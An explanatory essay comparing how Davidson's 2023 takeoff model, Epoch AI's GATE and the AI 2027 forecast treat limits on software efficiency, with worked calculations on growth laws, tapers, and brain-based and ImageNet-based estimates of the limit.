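# Limits on software efficiency in AI takeoff models: Davidson's 2023 model, GATE and AI 2027

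## Effective compute and what a limit on software efficiency does

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some useful work to matching, and then surpassing, people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers who forecast its length usually model a feedback loop in which AI takes over more of the work of AI research, and the faster research produces better AI. Some of the improvement comes from more and better computer chips, and the rest comes from software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and data that turn a given amount of computation into a capable system. Software progress could speed up most abruptly because it needs no new factories. How far software can improve is uncertain, and modellers have made very different assumptions about the limit.

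In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs.

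Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how AI automation affects output, consumption and investment, and how the extra output pays for further AI development.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts later in the process, with a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply. The forecast estimates how long it would take to get from that system to AI that far outperforms the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no increase in the computation available for training. Kokotajlo and Lifland published a revamped model at the end of December 2025.

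Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, or how fast AI systems improve, from impact takeoff, or how fast they change the world. Regulation or scarce equipment can delay the impact for decades after the capabilities arrive, whereas a limit on software efficiency affects capabilities first.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

AI developers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to train a model of a certain quality in some reference year, and a few years later needs only 10^23 FLOP for the same result because algorithms have improved. Each operation now achieves as much as ten did before, so software efficiency, written S, has risen from 1 at the reference date to 10, a gain of one order of magnitude (OOM). Two more tenfold improvements would bring S to 1,000,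 a total gain of 3 OOMs.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, S. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP when S is 10 has 10^25 effective FLOP, as much as ten times the hardware would have provided with the old algorithms. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report treats doubling S as exactly equivalent to doubling physical computation. He splits the effective compute of the largest training run into software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Because these multiply, their growth rates add up, so effective compute can keep growing through the other two if software efficiency stalls. Epoch AI's GATE also accounts for a difference between software and hardware progress, which is that a better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only the chips that manufacturers have yet to make.

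*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At 8 months per doubling, a tenfold gain (1 OOM) takes a little over two years.

Some software progress is hard to measure in effective compute. Eth and Davidson separate efficiency improvements, where a new system does roughly what an old one did with less computation, from capability improvements, where it does something the old one could not. Their example of a capability improvement is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for informative dialogue and giving it a simple interface. It is hard to say how many FLOP those changes were worth. Eth and Davidson count a capability improvement as a doubling of software if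 it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This matters for any limit on software, because there may be less room left to save computation than to improve software in this wider sense. Epoch AI lists a related weakness in its own model, which is that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and doesn't capture how an improvement can be worth more at one scale of computation than at another.

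### How research raises software efficiency

The models of Davidson and Epoch AI both borrow from the economics of innovation, in particular from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In words, software improves faster when more research goes into it, and each further proportional gain becomes harder as the easy ideas run out. In a formula:

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−φ)

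E is research effort and θ sets how productive that effort is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent φ represents diminishing returns. If φ is positive, growth falls as S rises, which economists call "fishing out". A negative φ would mean that past discoveries make the next ones easier.

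These exponents determine the returns to software research, r, which is the number of doublings in software output for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research doubles software output twice, while an r of 0.5 gives half a doubling. When λ is 1, r is 1/φ, and S grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power r.

When AI does the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which a fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as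 many papers as the last, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and each later one three-quarters as long as the one before. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. At exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long.

The evidence on whether r exceeds 1 in reality is imprecise. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers in the field, and Eth and Davidson report a median estimate for r of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. The number of researchers is a crude proxy for research effort, and the image-recognition estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one.

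The formula sets no maximum on S. If r is 0.5, raising S by 1 OOM requires 100 times the cumulative research, and raising it by 2 OOMs requires 10,000 times, but enough research always yields the next OOM. Slowing progress is therefore poor evidence for a ceiling, since ordinary diminishing returns can look the same for a long time. Progress can also be fast in absolute terms when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

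### Caps, tapers and falling returns

A modeller who believes that software has a maximum must add it to the growth law. The software limit, S_max, is the highest value of S that the model allows. Like S, it is a multiple of the efficiency at the reference date, so limits from models with different reference dates are not directly comparable. Headroom is the distance in OOMs between current efficiency and the limit. If the limit is 6 OOMs above efficiency at the reference date and software has gained 2 OOMs since then, the headroom is 4 OOMs.

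The simplest method is a hard cap. S grows exactly as it would with no limit until it reaches S_max, and then it stops growing. This is easy to program and interpret, but rather implausible as a description of research, because the last improvements before a true optimum are probably the hardest to find.

A taper slows software growth gradually by multiplying the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as S approaches the limit. If the factor is the share of the original headroom that remains, for example, then once half the headroom is gone, software grows at half the rate that the growth law alone would give. The limit therefore affects the path from the first step, and S approaches the limit without reaching it.

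Alternatively, the modeller can let r decline as headroom shrinks. This also makes each OOM require more research than the plain growth law would, so the two methods overlap. They differ in what the modeller has to specify, and the difference is clearest once AI does the research. Suppose AI is doing the research, the limit is 6 OOMs away, and r starts at 2 and falls in proportion to the remaining headroom. After 3 OOMs r has dropped to 1, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the one before, so the acceleration ends while software efficiency is still a factor of 1,000 below the limit. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower r eventually, though they regard the distance to those limits as extremely uncertain. In his review of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt counted the way returns fall near the limits among the "thorniest and most important questions in takeoff dynamics", and found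 it unclear how the model handled them.

### When a limit binds

A limit binds if removing it would noticeably change the simulated path. The test is to run the model with and without the limit, keeping every other input the same. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code for Davidson's model, includes a similar sensitivity analysis, which moves one parameter between conservative, best-guess and aggressive values while all the others stay at their best guess. Removing the limit is a stricter check, because a conservative and an aggressive limit can give similar results when both are very high, or when both are so low that they hold back progress early.

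A small calculation shows that whether software ever reaches the limit is a separate question. In this example, software would improve by 1 OOM a year indefinitely without a limit, but the limit is 6 OOMs above the starting point. The taper is the share of the original headroom that remains.

| Gain in software efficiency | Years with no limit | Years with a hard cap | Years with a taper |
|---|---|---|---|
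| 1 OOM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 OOMs | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 4 OOMs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 OOMs | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.8 |

With the taper, software reaches the halfway point 14 months late, while it is still a factor of 1,000 below the limit. The hard cap causes no delay in reaching that point. The same value of S_max can therefore have very different effects in different models.

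The effect of a limit also depends on the training requirement, which is the effective compute that a modeller thinks it takes to train AI that can do every task the model counts. If software had to supply 3 OOMs towards it in the example, the taper would bind and the hard cap would not. If hardware and spending contribute another 1 OOM a year and the requirement is 6 OOMs away in total, the model reaches it in 3 years without a limit. With the taper it takes about 3.4 years, so the delay shrinks from 14 months to about 5, because physical computation makes up for part of the shortfall in software.

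The example leaves out the feedback in the growth law, which can reduce or increase the slowdown from the taper. When people do the research, software that has advanced less is easier to improve, which offsets some of the taper. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, less efficient software means fewer or weaker AI researchers, which slows progress further. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, software research also depends on physical compute for experiments. Where a shortage of experiments already holds progress back, removing the software limit may change very little.

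When r is constant and above 1, a limit can also keep software efficiency from becoming infinite. In the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, the doubling times add up to 8 months, so the formula reaches infinite efficiency in that time. If nothing else in such a model stops this growth, the software limit must eventually change the path. That may happen only after full automation, the point at which AI can do all the tasks the model counts, so the date of full automation could be the same with or without the limit.

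## Davidson's 2023 model: a limit of about a trillionfold

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's model, the Full Takeoff Model, limits software gains to a factor of 10^12 by default. This second-hand figure is a single value rather than a range. It matches the ratio of the computation Davidson thinks it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms to the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years. The limit probably comes from this comparison, in which case the gain is measured from 2020.

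### The training requirement

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the model's three core equations, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each equation combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and a plentiful input can only partly make up for a scarce one. At every time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. It then calculates how much software, chips and spending grow before the next step.

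The conversion depends on the training requirement, for which Davidson's median is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His Open Philanthropy report explains that if experts in 2020 had received that much computation and two to five years to experiment with it, they could have trained AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks, which Davidson calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). He started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimates training computation by analogy with the brain and other biological systems. Cotra's median was 10^35 FLOP for AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Davidson added 1 OOM because he expects AGI to be harder. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI also used Cotra's method for GATE.

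The largest training run Davidson knew of in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That was about 11.5 OOMs short of the requirement, a gap he rounds to 12. The software limit is also about 12 OOMs, but it is a different quantity, because it applies to software alone, while better chips and larger budgets can cover much of the gap.

Full automation in this model means that AI could readily do all cognitive tasks in the economy and that there is enough computation to run AI in place of everyone now doing them. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes at a profit, and within a year if they made it a priority. The definition does not require organisations to have actually replaced their workers.

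### The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36. He based this gap of four orders of magnitude on several kinds of evidence, all of it weak.

Part of it concerns how much tasks differ in difficulty for AI. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of future GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. In his projections, passing 90% on the hardest benchmark takes 4 to 5 OOMs more training computation than on the easiest. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson reduces this to about 3 OOMs to allow for more efficient ways of scaling up models, then adds 2 because paid work is more varied than language benchmarks.

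Comparisons between human brains suggest a smaller gap. Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain might add 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times larger would then add about 110 points, which he thinks is enough to go from doing under 20% of tasks to nearly all of them. If training computation grows with the square of a model's size, this corresponds to 2 OOMs. The gap could also be smaller because companies may struggle to hand over only part of a job, so AI might do little paid work until it could do almost all of it. Davidson's weighted average of the evidence is 4 OOMs, but he would not be surprised by 1 or 8.

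The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to the averaging. The relevant distance is between the easiest and the hardest economically useful tasks for AI, so progress within a single skill is poor evidence. AI went through the whole human range at Go while it had barely started on many other kinds of work. The comparisons between brains give only a lower bound, and the reviewer argues that when lower bounds disagree, one should take the highest rather than the average. This would make the gap wider than 4 OOMs. If the requirement stays at 10^36, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation forward, because AI starts to help with research earlier. AI-assisted software research also covers more OOMs before full automation, so any slowdown from a software limit has more time to take effect.

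### How automation speeds up software research

At the pace Davidson's model assumes, people working without AI would take about 90 years to improve software a trillionfold. Davidson expects governments and companies to "wake up" to AI's economic potential when AI can do about 6% of tasks, after which cumulative spending on software research grows at 25% a year. He sets r, the returns to software research, at 1.25, so software efficiency grows at about 31% a year, or tenfold every seven and a half years.

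AI shortens this by doing some of the research. If it can do half the tasks in software research, people can put twice as much work into each remaining task. AI can also do far more work on its half than people did before, although the human tasks then become a bottleneck. In Davidson's formula, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks gives between 2 and 8 times the output, and automating three-quarters gives between 4 and 64 times. The exact multiple depends on how much computation is available to run AI on the automated tasks.

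The extra research raises software efficiency, which raises the effective compute of the next training run, and the resulting AI can do more tasks. Davidson also assumes that AI research is slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might be doing 40% of the tasks in hardware and software research. In his simulations, automation makes AI go from being able to do 20% of tasks in the economy to 100% about 2.5 times faster.

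The value of 1.25 for r is just above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress, but Davidson had little data to support it. He called the estimates in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He measured research effort using Tamay Besiroglu's counts of paper authors, adjusted for salaries. He calculated that effort grew between 2012 and 2020 by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs, but suspected that all three rates were too high. The best measurement of results he knew of was OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. He assumed that software for training AGI was improving more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, and described this as conservative.

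### How the limit probably works

In the model described in the *Takeoff speeds report*, each doubling of cumulative hardware research currently yields 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. This return falls towards 0 as chips approach physical limits, so hardware becomes harder to improve well before it reaches them. Davidson calls this adjustment conservative, because it comes on top of ordinary diminishing returns.

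The software limit probably works the same way as the hardware limit, because Davidson fits the same growth law to research spending and results for both. This is an inference, though, and the software limit could instead be a hard cap like the one in Cotra's earlier forecast, where software efficiency doubles every two to three years until it reaches a maximum.

The choice between a hard cap and a gradual decline in r makes a large difference even with 12 OOMs of headroom. Suppose r starts at 1.25 and falls in proportion to the remaining headroom. It reaches 1 after 2.4 OOMs, so the acceleration ends when software is about 250 times as efficient as at the start and still 9.6 OOMs below the limit. With a hard cap, r would stay at 1.25 until software was a trillion times as efficient as at the start. The proportional decline is only an illustration, and r would reach 1 later if it stayed flat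 for longer. But because r starts close to 1, even a small decline can end the acceleration.

### Deriving a trillion from the brain

Davidson uses 10^15 FLOP per second as a standard median estimate for the human brain, but cautions that this may not be a meaningful concept. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10^24 FLOP. Davidson's median estimate is that training AI to match people at cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the best possible algorithms could train such an AI with the brain's 10^24 FLOP, software would have improved by a factor of 10^36 / 10^24 = 10^12.

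The PaLM training run of 2022 used about three times as much computation as those 30 years of life. A trillionfold limit therefore implies that Google already had enough hardware to train AGI in 2022 and lacked only the software.

The calculation assumes that whatever neurons do is equivalent to some number of arithmetic operations. It also takes one adult as the standard, although most adults have learned a single occupation and full automation covers all cognitive tasks. If AI had to learn 1,000 occupations separately, each with a human lifetime of computation, training would take 10^27 FLOP and the limit would fall to 10^9. Systems that share most of what they learn would need much less computation, so the correction could be small.

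The estimate also assumes that learning starts at birth, though evolution has already shaped the brain's structure and instincts by then. Cotra's method gave a 10% probability that training would take more computation than evolution did, which Davidson lowered to 4%. Leaving evolution out is defensible for a limit on software, because S measures the computation in a training run, not the work of discovering how to design one. Human genes at least show that some design can learn from 30 years of experience.

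The limit is a ratio, so it has to rise or fall in proportion to the training requirement. Davidson considered requirements from 10^33 to 10^39 in his main scenarios, and also ran his simulations with a median of 10^31 because some people regard 10^36 as too high. The table shows the limit that the brain comparison implies for each requirement, and how much computation AGI would need at the limit if a modeller changed the requirement but left the limit at 10^12.

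| Training requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Software limit from the brain comparison | FLOP to train AGI at a fixed limit of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 10^7 | 10^19 |
| 10^33 | 10^9 | 10^21 |
| 10^36 | 10^12 | 10^24 |
| 10^39 | 10^15 | 10^27 |

Davidson estimates that OpenAI used about 10^19 FLOP to train GPT-1, an early language model with 117 million parameters. Someone who lowers the training requirement to 10^31 FLOP and keeps the trillionfold limit therefore assumes that, with perfect software, the computation used to train GPT-1 would be enough to train AI that does every cognitive task. That might be true, but a comparison with the brain doesn't support it. Davidson's simulations draw many combinations of inputs at random, with correlations between them. The correlations he lists as most important link the training requirement to the 20%-to-100% gap and to investment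 growth, and link investment in different areas of AI to each other. None of these involves the software limit.

The comparison also concerns training, but the model multiplies the computation for running AI by software efficiency too. Davidson estimates that running one AGI with 2020 algorithms takes 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times his figure for the brain. After a trillionfold improvement it would take 10^4, or one hundred-billionth of what the brain uses. The brain is therefore evidence for about 12 OOMs of possible improvement in training but only 1 OOM in running AI. Eth and Davidson's wider definition of software progress narrows this gap somewhat, because it can count better thinking as a gain even if each AI uses as much computation as before. A single limit of 10^12 for both uses still needs some justification besides the brain.

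### The case for a limit this high

The best argument for a very high limit is that a low one is implausible if the training requirement is correct. If the requirement is 10^36 FLOP and software can improve only a millionfold, the best possible algorithm would still need 10^30 FLOP, about a million times the roughly 10^24 that a person uses to learn the same things. Digital hardware might be worse suited to some of what neurons do, but a permanent disadvantage of that size would need an explanation.

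There are also reasons to think software could surpass the brain. The reviewer suggests that artificial neural networks might match it with 1% as many synapses, because they have less noise, run sequential steps faster and learn by backpropagation, which traces errors back through the network to adjust its connections. The brain was under no particular evolutionary pressure to minimise arithmetic operations, so it may be far from the optimum.

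Software gains may also be worth more at larger scales, which effective compute does not capture. The reviewer cites measurements by Droppo and Elibol (2021) comparing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. If the pattern continued, an LSTM would need about 10 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 10^36. Estimates from today's training runs would then understate the gain from one such advance by a factor of about 150, and the gain from three by a factor of several million.

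This extrapolates a long way from one change of architecture. It also makes the software limit harder to define, because if an algorithm's value depends on scale, no single S_max describes how good software can get. A modeller has to state the size of training run at which the limit applies.

A high limit doesn't imply that software will reach it, since diminishing returns or a shortage of computation for experiments can stall progress far below it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the distance to software's "effective limits" as a separate, uncertain input.

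### Objections and caveats

The reviewer who thinks networks might surpass the brain also distrusts comparing the two in FLOP. An error in that comparison would affect both numbers in the ratio, because Cotra's method also uses the brain to estimate the training requirement. If a network needs only a hundredth of the brain's assumed 10^15 FLOP per second, the equivalent of 30 years of learning drops to 10^22 FLOP. If training computation grows with the square of model size, as Davidson assumes elsewhere, the requirement drops by 4 OOMs to 10^32. The limit then falls from 10^12 to 10^10. The requirement has fallen by more than the limit, so software has to improve less before AI can do all tasks.

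The requirement also depends on how long the trained AI may think. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that such trade-offs could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs or more. The reviewer thinks the case for these trade-offs is strong enough that the model should include them by default. A reduction of 1 to 3 OOMs would lower the limit to between 10^9 and 10^11, if the human side of the comparison stays at 10^24.

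Kannegieter raised a more basic problem in comments to Davidson. The requirement presupposes that 2020 algorithms would produce AGI given enough computation. Kannegieter expects that models will eventually do more with less data and computation, but thinks the field is still a major breakthrough or two away from that. If scaling up existing language models is unlikely to produce AGI, Kannegieter argues, developers will probably need more than additional computation. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* makes a related argument and lists things that language models of the time did badly. If no amount of computation would have been enough in 2020, the requirement has no finite value, and dividing it by the brain's 10^24 FLOP does not give a limit on software efficiency.

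Davidson acknowledges that his framework depends on this premise, and that it assumes developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods. He gives a probability of about 6% that AI makes more than ten years of progress in one jump around the human range. Such a breakthrough could appear in the model as a sudden rise in S, provided the older methods would also have worked at some enormous scale. However, the brain is an awkward standard for this framework because it shows what some learning system can do, and improved 2020 methods may not be able to match it. Their limit could be well below 10^12 even if the brain comparison is otherwise sound.

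His framework also leaves out data and the environments in which AI systems practise. He says this limitation could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more of both. The omission also affects the brain comparison, because a person needs 30 years of suitable experience as well as 10^24 FLOP. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would still need equally good experience to learn from.

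Davidson named the seven inputs that most affect the length of takeoff, ranking the training requirement first, the 20%-to-100% gap second and the returns to software research fourth. The software limit was not among the seven. A limit with 12 OOMs of headroom could easily have little effect on the years before full automation. But the ranking only compares the values he tried for each input, so it does not show what would happen if the limit were thousands or millions of times lower.

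## GATE: a limit of about ten thousandfold

Epoch AI's GATE allows software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was at the start of 2025. That is 4 OOMs of headroom, compared with about 12 in Davidson's model. Epoch AI calls the parameter "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments for its value, which give results up to 8 OOMs apart. Epoch AI has published GATE's equations in full, so readers can calculate how strongly the limit slows software progress at each level of efficiency.

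### The software equations

GATE starts from the growth law that Davidson's model also uses, but measures research effort in dollars. Without a limit, software efficiency would grow at the rate

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is yearly spending on software research. GATE then multiplies this rate by a taper:

growth rate of S = g × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S(0))

S(0), the value at the start of 2025, is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the fraction is the share of the original headroom that remains. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form, with its own limit.

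Suppose software has become 100 times as efficient as in 2025 and the limit is 10^4. Two of the four OOMs remain, so the taper is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5, which halves the growth rate. In the March 2025 paper that introduced GATE, φ is 0.32. Since 100^(−0.32) is about 0.23, diminishing returns alone would cut growth to about 23% of its initial rate. Combined with the taper, they cut it to about 11%. Epoch AI sets initial growth at 70% a year, so if research spending had stayed constant, software would now be improving by about 8% a year.

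| Software efficiency (2025 = 1) | Growth left by diminishing returns | Growth left by the taper | Growth left by both | Yearly growth at constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 10 | 48% | 75% | 36% | 25% |
| 100 | 23% | 50% | 11% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 25% | 3% | 2% |

Offsetting the slowdown with extra spending is expensive. The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget raises growth by only 10%. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for the labour of people working on Stockfish, a chess program. It multiplied this by 0.35 because part of any extra money goes to higher salaries and other research prices rather than more research. With λ at 0.14, making up for the taper at S = 100 takes about 140 times as much spending. Making up for diminishing returns as well takes about 5 million times the initial $5 billion a year, which is more than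 200 times gross world product (about $110 trillion). Even with no limit, returning to 70% growth would cost about $190 trillion a year. With these exponents, the rapid phase of software progress is over by S = 100 whether or not there is a limit.

The exponents are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI obtained φ = 0.32 by dividing the labour exponent of 0.4 by 1.25, its estimate of r, the returns to software research. But the equation uses the spending exponent of 0.14, and 0.14/0.32 gives a return per dollar of only 0.44. Epoch AI's online documentation lists 0.14 for λ and 1.25 for the ratio of λ to φ, which implies that φ is about 0.11. With that value, diminishing returns alone would reduce the growth rate at S = 100 to about 60% of its initial level, and adding the taper would reduce it to about 30%.

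The limit matters far more with the lower φ. Without a limit, spending about $200 billion a year would restore 70% growth at S = 100. The taper raises the required spending to about $28 trillion, a quarter of gross world product. Epoch AI counts the returns to research among the most important parameters in GATE, so anyone testing the software limit needs to know which φ the simulation uses.

GATE also differs from Davidson's model in how AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that better software in GATE speeds up research only indirectly, by raising economic output. A "social planner", an imagined decision-maker who maximises the lifetime wellbeing of a typical household, chooses how much of that output to spend on research. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's approach. They report that GATE's approach makes takeoff less abrupt, although GATE's timelines are slightly shorter.

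If a modeller kept GATE's taper but let software feed straight back into research, whether progress could accelerate would depend on the size of the limit. With the labour exponent of 0.4 and φ = 0.32, r is 1.25. If research effort rises in proportion to S, each 1% gain in software efficiency adds 0.4% to the growth rate through extra research and removes 0.32% through diminishing returns, a net gain of 0.08%. The taper removes a further 1/(2.3 × headroom in OOMs) per cent. With 4 OOMs of headroom this is 0.11%, so growth slows from the first step even though r is above 1. Acceleration needs more than about 5.4 OOMs of headroom, so growth would accelerate for the first 6.6 OOMs under a limit of 10^12 but never under a limit of 10^4.

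### Ten thousand or a hundred thousand

The March 2025 paper gives two values for the limit. Its parameter table lists a default of 10^4 and a range from 50 to 10^8, but the explanation beneath the table is headed 10^5. The intended default is almost certainly 10^4, because that explanation ends with an expectation of another 4 orders of magnitude of progress, Epoch AI's online documentation gives 10,000, and Kokotajlo and Lifland also report 10,000 as the default.

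Nearby passages contain similar slips. The heading for initial research spending gives $10 billion a year, while the calculation below it and the table both give $5 billion. The table lists a default of 0.0625 for λ, which is below the listed range's minimum of 0.14. The 10^5 may be left over from an earlier draft.

The discrepancy is fairly small compared with the full range of values. This table shows how much growth the taper leaves under different limits, before accounting for any diminishing returns.

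| Software limit | At S = 10 | At S = 100 | At S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | out of reach | out of reach |
| 10^4 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 10^5 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 10^8 | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| 10^12 | 92% | 83% | 75% |

Other things equal, software grows 20% faster with a limit of 10^5 than with a limit of 10^4 at S = 100, and 60% faster at S = 1,000.

The documentation has the same default as the paper but a wider range, from 100 to 10^12. It is undated but appears to be the later text, since it repeats the paper's arguments with some explanations added. The paper's maximum was 10^8, although two of Epoch AI's three arguments point to gains of about 10 and 12 OOMs. The documentation's range includes both.

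Users of the interactive version can choose their own limit. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the inputs, not as its own predictions. It also warns that GATE searches for the planner's best choices numerically and that the search can fail for some inputs. It suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump. A user who raises S_max to test whether the software limit binds could otherwise mistake a search error for a real change in the date of full automation.

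### The least computation that could learn ImageNet

Epoch AI's most detailed argument is about how little computation could train a good image classifier. It uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing whether a program can tell apart 1,000 classes of object.

The argument begins with a mathematical result from Bubeck and Sellke (2022) that a network needs at least about n × d parameters to fit n data points in d dimensions smoothly, meaning that tiny changes in the input don't make the output jump. For ImageNet, Epoch AI takes n to be 1,000, the number of classes. It takes d to be 40 because Pope and colleagues (2021) found that its pictures vary in only about 40 independent ways, despite their hundreds of thousands of pixels. The smallest adequate network would then have 40,000 parameters.

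The next step is the amount of data. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels contains about 4,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms could manage with a tenth as many. Four hundred patches for each of 1,000 classes makes 400,000 data points. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per data point, so the minimum is

6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10^11 FLOP.

An H100, which Epoch AI uses as its hardware benchmark, could do this in about a ten-thousandth of a second. ViT-Huge/14, which Epoch AI treats as the state of the art on ImageNet, classifies about 89% of pictures correctly and took 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The ratio is 4 × 10^10, or 10.6 OOMs, which Epoch AI rounds to 10.

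The weakest step is the choice of n. Bubeck and Sellke define n as the number of training examples, but Epoch AI uses the number of classes, which in effect assumes that a network could learn each class from a single picture. People can sometimes do that with an unfamiliar object, but only after years of looking at other things. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million pictures. Using that number for n raises the minimum to about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP and reduces the possible gain to about 4.4 OOMs.

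That is close to GATE's default but gives it little support. Because n affects both the size of the network and the amount of data, changing n tenfold moves the answer by 2 OOMs. The theorem also concerns fitting the training pictures, and a network that fits those may still fail on new ones. Finally, the estimate has to be extended from recognising objects to doing every task in the economy. A narrow task could have much more room for savings than general ability does, because a big network trained on many pictures may learn a lot that the task never needs.

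The dates also differ slightly, because ViT-Huge/14 is several years older than GATE's starting point. If algorithms improved by 0.4 OOMs a year in the four years before 2025, about 1.6 OOMs of the possible gain had already happened by then, which leaves about 9 OOMs of the original estimate.

### The brain comparison and the past decade

Epoch AI's second argument is Davidson's comparison between the training requirement and 30 years of computation in a human brain, which gives 12 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI treats this as roughly the top of its range, but accepts that algorithms might eventually surpass the brain.

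Here too, some of the gain may predate 2025, since Davidson's training requirement is for 2020 algorithms. If efficiency rose by 0.4 OOMs a year from 2020 to 2025, 10 OOMs of gain would remain. At the slower pace Davidson assumed, a doubling every two and a half years, 11.4 OOMs would remain. Both figures are far above GATE's default.

GATE's low limit is also hard to reconcile with its high training requirement of 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Even if software reached the 10^4 limit, training AI to do all tasks would take about 300 million times as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years. Epoch AI doesn't explain why so large a gap would remain.

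Only the argument from past progress produces a limit of 10^4. Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who studied computer vision, estimated that algorithms improve roughly 2.5-fold a year, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At that pace, software gained about 4 OOMs in the decade after 2014. Epoch AI thinks another 4 OOMs is reasonable to expect and gives it a probability above 50%.

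Taken literally, this points to a limit above 10^4. If software will more likely than not gain at least 4 more OOMs, Epoch AI's median forecast for the gain is above 4 OOMs, and the limit cannot be lower than the gain. The taper makes the mismatch worse because it keeps software below the limit, so a simulation with the default setting rules out an outcome that Epoch AI considers more likely than not.

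The argument also depends on the starting year. Counting from 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives about 5 orders of magnitude of past progress instead of 4.

Another of Epoch AI's assumptions suggests a lower limit. Epoch AI sets initial software growth at 70% a year, or about 0.23 OOMs, because it expects progress towards automating all tasks to be slower than progress on particular benchmarks. If software had improved at this pace since 2014, the past gain would be only 2.3 OOMs, and repeating it would imply a limit of about 200. Epoch AI discounts the rate of progress for this reason but not the amount of progress remaining. Applying the discount to both would put the default limit close to the bottom of the documentation's range.

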